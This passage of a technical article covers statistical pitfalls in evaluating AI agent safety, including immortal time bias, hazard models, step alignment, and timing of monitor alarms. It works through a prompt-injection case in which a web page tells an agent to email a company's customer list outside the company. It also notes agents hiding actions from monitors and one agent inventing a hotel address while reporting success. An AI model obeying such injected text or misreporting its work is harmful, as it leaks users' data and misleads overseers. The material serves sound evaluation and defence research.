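The 344 early failures count under both policies because they are compatible with both. At step 5, the analyst removes 328 copies from each group and counts the remaining 328 in each group twice. Both groups then have an unsafe rate of 65%, which is the true rate over ten steps. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a careless analysis suggested that the treatment cut the death rate by 44%. An analysis designed like a trial found no clear benefit, in line with an actual trial.

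### Hazard models

The hazard at step t is the probability that an episode turns unsafe at that step, given that it is still running. A hazard model uses one row per step instead of one per episode, and each episode contributes rows only until it ends. A common form is

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βXₜ

where αₜ allows the basic risk to differ between steps, Xₜ is 1 if a check has already happened, and β is the effect of the check. In the example with 1,000 episodes, there are 498 unsafe actions in 4,976 steps without an earlier check, and 154 in 1,537 steps with one. Both rates are 10%, so β is zero. The model reaches the right answer without discarding any episodes, because the steps before a check count as unchecked.

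The αₜ terms matter because unchecked steps tend to come earlier. If early steps were riskier, a model with one constant rate would again make the check look protective. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* warns about this error in medical studies.

The hazard also helps to interpret when failures happen. In the example, every step is equally risky, but 29% of unsafe actions occur in the first two of ten steps because more episodes are still running then. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* found that the first unsafe behaviour came within two turns in 54.7% of its unsafe episodes. To tell whether those turns were more dangerous than later ones, an analyst would need to know how many episodes, including safe ones, were still running at each turn.

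Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a hazard model to agents based on eight language models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take a small reward that ended the episode, and agents that waited to the end received twice as much. About 6% took the small reward at the first step, and the overall risk was low after that. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding was slightly harmful, raising the odds of taking the small reward by about 10%. The researchers set this requirement before each episode began, which avoids immortal time. Comparing agents by how many questions they actually asked would not have avoided it, because an agent that took the reward at once had little chance to ask any.

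That model uses the same αₜ for all eight language models. But GPT-4o mini had a nearly constant risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had both early and late peaks. The estimated effects therefore average over quite different patterns.

The paper also analyzes failures alone. Among agents that gave up, those whose explanations had more words such as "because" and "but" contradicted themselves more often. The rate was 1.89% in the highest quarter and 0.43% in the lowest. The paper takes this as evidence that elaborate reasoning isn't a sign of reliability. But it has no explanations from agents that kept waiting, so it can't show whether more elaborate reasoning made giving up more or less likely. An explanation that argues for both options is also likely to contain the word "but".

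A hazard model still needs data on common causes. If agents check themselves mainly when a task is going badly, episodes with a check may have a higher risk afterwards even if the check helps.

### Monitors and step limits

A monitor that stops suspicious episodes can reverse the apparent effect of an action. Suppose an agent that searches for passwords goes on to act unsafely 60% of the time if not stopped, compared with 10% for an agent that doesn't search. The monitor stops 90% of the episodes with a search, right after the search. If it picks them at random, only 6% of episodes with a search end in an unsafe action, so searching seems to make unsafe actions less likely. Leaving out the stopped episodes would then recover the 60%. But a good monitor stops the most dangerous episodes, so the rate among the remaining ones would be lower than 60%.

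Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes recording each way an episode can end as a separate event. An agent can complete the task, stop safely, or produce an effect outside its permitted scope, and a monitor can end the episode first. If the risks are constant, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K steps is

F(K) = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

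where e is the risk of that effect at each step and h is the combined risk of all the endings. With e = 0.1 and no other endings, F(10) is 65%. If a monitor also stops 20% of episodes at each step, h is 0.3 and F(10) falls to 32%. The monitor has made the system safer, but the agent is as likely as before to act unsafely at any step it reaches. Anyone comparing two agents under different monitors would need e as well as the final rate.

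A monitor that only observes doesn't change this process, although the recorded risk will be too low if the agent hides its actions from the monitor. A fixed step limit also doesn't distort estimates up to that limit, because it cuts off every episode at the same step whatever the agent is doing. But the record must distinguish running out of steps from failing. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 79 didn't make this distinction. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and none reported everything needed to estimate all the risks.

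### Where to line up the episodes

When episodes differ in length, their steps have no natural correspondence. Numbering steps from the start of each episode makes it easy to see which episodes are still running at a given step. However, one agent may have nearly finished by step 5 while another is still reading its instructions, so an effect that belongs to one stage of the work can be spread over many step numbers and become hard to find.

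Counting back from the end creates a false association in the self-check example, though it lines up the unsafe actions, which is attractive for studying what leads to them. Safe episodes all end at step 10, so their last three steps never include a check made just before step 5. Unsafe episodes that end at step 5, 6 or 7 can include one, and about 14% of all unsafe episodes do. The check therefore appears to make unsafe actions more likely, even though it has no effect and appeared to make them less likely in the static table.

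*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how this kind of alignment has misled medical research. In the first study of Lyme disease, in 1976, researchers selected patients who already had arthritis. They identified the rash that often comes before the arthritis but missed the tick bite that comes before both. Similarly, an analyst who looked back a few steps from each unsafe action would find the password search in the archive episode but could miss an instruction planted much earlier.

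Counting back from the end also uses information that nobody has during an episode. Yuan and colleagues trained models to predict childbirth from medical insurance records dating from three months before delivery. The models did well on other records chosen in the same way, but much worse when used to predict the year's births from January records, when many of the women were not yet pregnant. A monitor trained on the last few steps before unsafe actions could fail in the same way, because it would have to run without information about how close an agent is to an unsafe action.

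The third option is to line up episodes at a shared event, such as the first denial. This compares agents at a similar stage, but it leaves out episodes without a denial, and anything that affects whether an agent is denied can introduce selection bias. If the comparison group never had the event, it is also unclear which step to count from. For example, counting from the check in checked episodes and from step 1 in unchecked ones would give first-step risks of 10% and 15%, because all the episodes that fail early are in the unchecked group.

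*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (Morita, Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching on time removes this error. Each treated patient is matched with one who has gone equally long without treatment, and follow-up for both starts when the treated patient begins treatment. For agents, an episode checked at step 5 would be matched with one still running and unchecked at step 5, even if that one was checked later. In data on patients taking statins, starting follow-up for everyone at entry to the study, as the Canadian steroid study did, made a second drug appear to reduce heart attacks and strokes by 17%. Starting it at treatment for treated patients and at entry for the others gave a 13% increase, and matching gave an 18% increase.

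### When unsafe actions are rare

The practical reason for collecting only failures is that they are rare. If agents act unsafely once in 1,000 episodes, 100,000 episodes will contain about 100 unsafe ones. Having a language model code all the others is expensive, and a nested case-control design avoids most of that work. For each episode that turns unsafe at step t, the analyst randomly draws a few others from those still running at step t. If the analyst draws four for each unsafe episode, about 500 episodes need coding instead of 100,000.

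An episode drawn for comparison may itself turn unsafe later, and excluding it for that reason would use information from the future. According to *Simultaneously Dealing With Immortal Time Bias and Residual Confounding*, this design estimates the same effect as a hazard model fitted to all the data if the effect multiplies the risk by the same factor throughout. An analyst who also wants to learn a graph from the sample must record each episode's probability of being drawn and weight the episode accordingly.

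Logging blocked attempts provides more examples from the same episodes. Bouke cites a study in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but completed them in 41%. A dataset that recorded only completed actions would have labeled half of the runs with an attempt as safe, and any graph learned from it would mix the causes of attempting an action with the causes of succeeding.

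## At which step does an episode become unsafe?

A hazard model needs to know the step at which each episode turned unsafe, and so does anyone deciding what to repair. Researchers define that step in several ways:

- **Outside source:** the step at which a harmful influence entered the episode.
- **Decisive error:** the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome.
- **First visible sign:** the first step that a monitor could have recognised as dangerous.
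- **Commitment step:** the last step at which redrawing the agent's decision still changes the outcome detectably.
- **Harmful act:** the step that carries out the harm.

### Five answers for one episode

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The agent finds the page at step 1 and opens it at step 2. The page contains injected text telling the agent to email the company's customer list to an outside address. The agent adds this to its plan at step 3, fetches the list at step 4 and sends it at step 5. An evaluator then reruns the agent many times from each of the last three steps:

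| Rerun from | Reruns in which the agent sends the list |
|---|---|
| Step 3, plan | 40% |
| Step 4, fetch | 90% |
| Step 5, send | 100% |

The outside source is step 2, where the agent opens the page. The task required this, so the decisive error is the plan at step 3. The first visible sign is also step 3 if the monitor has access to the agent's plans, but step 4 if it has only the tool calls. The commitment step is 4, because redrawing the decision there still saves the list in 10% of runs, while redrawing step 5 never does.

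| Definition | Step | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside source | 2 | Filter web pages, or mark their text as untrusted |
| Decisive error | 3 | Train the agent to ignore instructions in tool results |
| First visible sign | 3 or 4 | Alert a person when the agent starts something the user didn't ask for |
| Commitment step | 4 | Require approval before the agent reads customer data |
| Harmful act | 5 | Block email to unknown addresses |

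If the agent never sends the list when the page has no injected text, then the injected text raised the risk from zero to 40%, the plan raised it to 90%, and the fetch raised it to 100%. The commitment rule selects the fetch, which added the least risk of the three.

Harm may still be preventable when the rate is 100%. Without intervention, the agent always sends the email at step 5, but a mail filter could still stop it. Having the agent decide again works in 60% of runs at step 3 and rarely works later, whereas blocking the email works until it is sent. But blocking email doesn't remove the injected text, and the agent might upload the list somewhere instead. If the company can rerun the agent, knowing the risk at each step is more useful than identifying a single step.

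### Signals, boundaries and last chances

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these ideas to train a monitor that judges each action before it runs. The paper labels the signal (the first agent action that reveals preparation for the unsafe one), the boundary (the first action that breaks the rules) and the last preventable step. A risky web page does not count as a signal until the agent acts on it. In the example, the signal is step 3 and the last preventable step is 5. The boundary is step 4 if the agent had no permission to fetch the list for this task, and step 5 otherwise. Training rewards the monitor for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking for clarification between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent at the boundary or later.

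The training data include 512 unsafe traces, each paired with a harmless one. The two traces are identical until the boundary, where they differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. An alarm before that point would also stop the harmless episode, so an earlier alarm is not always better.

Gu and colleagues tested the timing of alarms on 1,260 unsafe traces. The larger version of their monitor first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of them, and intervened too late or not at all in 10.9%. Across a wider set of benchmarks, the monitor AgentDoG intervened too late or not at all on 8.2% of unsafe traces, but flagged 58.7% of safe ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 18.0% and 17.5%.

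These figures depend on labels that one language model wrote and another checked. Nobody reran the agents to see whether stopping them at the labelled step would have prevented the harm. Gu and colleagues defend the labels by pointing out that monitors score almost the same whether or not an alarm has to come in time. This is good evidence that the labels are not too early, but labels that were too late would also produce similar scores.

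*DreamGuard* (2026) gives each proposed action one score for immediate harm and another for the risk that has built up so far, so fetching the customer list could score low for immediate harm and high for accumulated risk. *AURA-Eval* (2026) marks a risk trigger, which always comes from the user or the environment, and an execution point, which is the first action after the trigger that shows the agent's decision. Safe episodes have an execution point too, because the agent can decide to ignore the trigger. An analyst could therefore align safe and unsafe episodes at the execution point and compare what came before, which isn't possible with a decisive error because only failed episodes have one.

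### Delayed triggers and failures without an attacker

ATBench, published in April 2026, includes traces in which the danger is set up long before it takes effect. The agent might receive a permission or a tool result early on and have a chance to misuse it later. The safe and unsafe versions share the same setup and diverge only when the agent acts on it, so the setup makes the harm possible but doesn't determine whether it happens.

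The benchmark doesn't label individual steps. For each unsafe trace, annotators name the earliest factor that made it risky, the main unsafe behaviour and the main harm, so they don't have to choose between source, error and consequence. Li and colleagues found that models are much better at detecting unsafe traces than at explaining what made them unsafe. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 76.7 for detecting unsafe traces, but identified the right source in only 33.6% of them and the right behaviour in 13.5%. Three people who labelled 50 of the traces averaged 84.7% for the source and 67.3% for the behaviour. Some behaviour categories are evidently hard to tell apart, but that explains only part of the gap.

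Long delays did not seem to reduce the strongest models' accuracy. GPT-5.4 was right on 96% of the traces chosen to test long delays, compared with 84.6% of unsafe traces in general. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 20.7% on unsafe traces in general to 6% on the long-delay traces. All the models worked from finished traces, however, which is easier than detecting during the setup that something will go wrong later.

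*HINTBench*, also from April 2026, covers episodes with no attacker. It has 596 traces, averaging 24 steps, and 430 of them are risky. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made most of the risky traces by inserting one to three errors into a safe trace and having a model rewrite it to fit them. In one trace, the agent looks up the addresses of several hotels. When one lookup fails, the agent invents an address and reports that it found them all.

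No outside source planted anything in that episode, so there is no source to identify, even if the diagnosis requires one. An episode can also have no single decisive error. The risky traces have 2.3 labelled errors on average, and if two errors would each have caused harm alone, correcting only one of them leaves the episode unsafe.

Models again did better at judging the whole trace than at finding the step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 (F1 averaged over safe and unsafe traces) for detection and 58.2 for locating the risky steps. The scoring for location is lenient, since an answer counts as correct if it is within three steps of the label. In the customer-list example, any answer from step 2 to step 5 would count as correct, whichever definition the annotators had used. When the model also had to identify which of twelve kinds of error had occurred, it scored 36.1, compared with 73.2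 for people.

### What partial traces reveal

Wang and colleagues tested earlier detection by cutting each unsafe trace just after its first risky action and mixing these with partial traces from safe episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 80.3 on the full traces to 64.4 on the partial ones, mostly because it classified unsafe traces as safe. The comparison isn't exact, since the full test had about three times as many unsafe traces as safe ones and the partial test had equal numbers. But the partial unsafe traces already included the risky action, so the model did not have to predict anything. Some errors are apparently hard to recognise until their consequences appear, which is a problem for any definition based on the first visible sign.

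*JANUS* (2026) reports a steadier improvement for its own guard model, averaged over three benchmarks. Given the first quarter of each trace, the guard missed 28.0% of attacks. This fell to 17.5% with half the trace, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it.

TRACES (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) estimates after each step how likely the episode is to end unsafely. A separate language model reads the trace, and a small network tracks how that model's internal activations change from step to step. Training uses only a safe or unsafe label for each whole episode. On ATBench traces cut at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, TRACES had an average AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.629 for the best alternative. The same version classified 83.0% of full traces correctly.

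This version ranked partial traces well, but at its chosen threshold it flagged 47.5% of the unsafe traces before their last step, while one version of AgentDoG flagged 54.5%.

In unsafe episodes, TRACES scores rise partly because training explicitly pushes later scores above earlier ones, so a rising score doesn't necessarily show that danger is building up. In one ten-step trace, the agent recorded personal information, used access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations and finally created a checkout session that nobody had confirmed. The score jumped at step 6, well before the end.

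The early separation on ATBench may also arise because some of the safe versions contain no risk at all, so a detector could do well just by noticing whether a trace contains something risky. *StepGuard* (2026) judges whether a risk is present separately from whether the agent acts unsafely, because an agent can meet a risk and handle it correctly. In the customer-list example, a detector that spots the injected text at step 2 has found a real danger, but 60% of the reruns from step 3 end safely.

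It is unclear how much the order of steps helps TRACES detect unsafe episodes. Li and colleagues replaced the part of TRACES that follows the sequence with one that scores each step separately. On ATBench, early AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.779 to 0.761, but the share of unsafe episodes detected from full traces fell from 91.9% to 61.6%. On ASSE-Safety, early AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.649. Even the simpler version probably used some information about order, because the activations at each step can reflect all the earlier text.

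Treating an unsafe episode as unsafe from the start can make early alarms less reliable. When Li and colleagues gave every partial trace the label of the finished episode, early detection rose from 41.4% to 86.9%, but the share of early alarms that were correct fell from 75.9% to 56.6%. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) explains that such labels are a problem because a failed episode may begin with sound actions that also occur in successful ones.

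A predictor can also wait until it is confident enough to make a prediction. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this, though it predicts whether agents will complete their tasks, not whether they will act safely. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. The decisive steps come at different stages in different tasks, so no fixed step number would work for all of them.

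### Warning signs that are not causes

Suppose the injected text also tells the agent to write in capital letters. Capital letters would then be an excellent warning sign, but forcing the agent to write in lower case would not protect the customer list. An association is therefore enough for monitoring but not for repair, which has to address a cause. CASPIAN, for example, can detect a cascade early from links that may not be causal.

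In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks, which gave 357 traces. They assigned each step a risk level, based mainly on the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far and the most powerful kind of tool it had used. They used the observed changes between levels to calculate the chance of a violation within the next five steps, and called a level a "point of no return" if that chance exceeded 85%.

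The type of task affects both the risk level and the outcome, which distorts comparisons between levels when all tasks are pooled. In the pooled data, the chance of a violation was 46.3% at the "mild" level and 29.5% at the "critical" level, but moving an agent from mild to critical would not make it safer. Mild steps are more common in research and communication tasks, where every episode ended in a violation. In those tasks, the risk at the mild level was 85.1%, while in system administration and debugging the risk was below 5% at every level.

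The paper's monitor takes the type of task into account. On 72 test traces, it detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe traces. But the monitor may have learned little more than which tasks are risky, so these results may not show that danger builds up in a recognisable way. By the paper's counts, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent has done anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%).

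The definition of a violation makes this worse. The labels do not depend on what an email says, so an agent that reads sensitive data, removes it properly and sends a clean summary can still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. Such a monitor could still help decide which episodes a person should watch, but it provides very little information about which step to repair.

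TRACES has a similar limit. Its training produced eight recurring patterns, and Li and colleagues looked at the steps that matched each pattern most strongly. For one pattern, 96.7% of these steps came from unsafe episodes. In these steps, a tool typically returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on. Carrying on may well be the mistake that leads to harm, but the pattern could also be a by-product of how a language model wrote the traces and their tool results. An evaluator could find out by replacing the irrelevant page with the right one and rerunning the agent.

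### When did the agent decide?

The company might ask the agent, and the agent might reply that it decided to send the list as soon as it read the page at step 2. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) calls the error of taking such a reply as proof "deferred commitment". The reply comes from the model's state after the question, when the record already contains the agent's actions, so it may be an explanation the model constructed afterwards.

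Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was shown ten options and told to choose one secretly and reply only that it had done so. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models named options across the whole range, and repeated questions often produced different answers. When the text already specified a secret choice, the models could keep to it, giving it about 99.9% of their probability.

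In a further test, a model made a random choice, which was added to the record. The model's later answers followed that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed it too.

The same reasoning applies to the customer list. All the reruns from step 3 share the same record up to that point, yet only 40% of them send the list. So at step 2 the agent had a 40% chance of sending the list and had not yet decided whether to, whatever it says afterwards. Once the plan was in the record, the agent usually followed it, as the models in the guessing game followed a choice already written down.

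This argument rules out a decision specific to one run, but not a disposition that all the runs share. If every rerun from step 3 had sent the list, the outcome would have been settled before the agent wrote any plan, and a probe of its activations might have detected that. The guessing game is also far simpler than an agent's task.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "commitment" in another sense. It measures how similar the model's activations are at a given step across several runs of an agent on the same input. High similarity suggests that the agent has settled on one reading of the task, but similarity can be just as high when that reading is wrong. The measure doesn't show whether the outcome is unsafe or whether redrawing the next action would change it.

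### When one row per episode is enough

Many decisions don't depend on knowing which step made an episode unsafe. If the company wants to know whether filtering web pages prevents leaks, it can assign the filter at random and record the results in a static table with one column for the filter and one for the leak. Adding a column for injected text would also show how often the agent encounters such text without leaking anything. If the agent never needs to email anyone outside the company, removing that ability is sensible whichever step an analyst would blame.

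The static table isn't enough when the repair has to act during the episode, because someone must decide where to require approval and whether a monitor's warning comes early enough to use. Gu and colleagues found that the monitor Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe traces, but only 24.4% before it was too late to prevent the harm. A static table with one column for the alarm and one for the outcome would make the late alarms look as useful as the timely ones.
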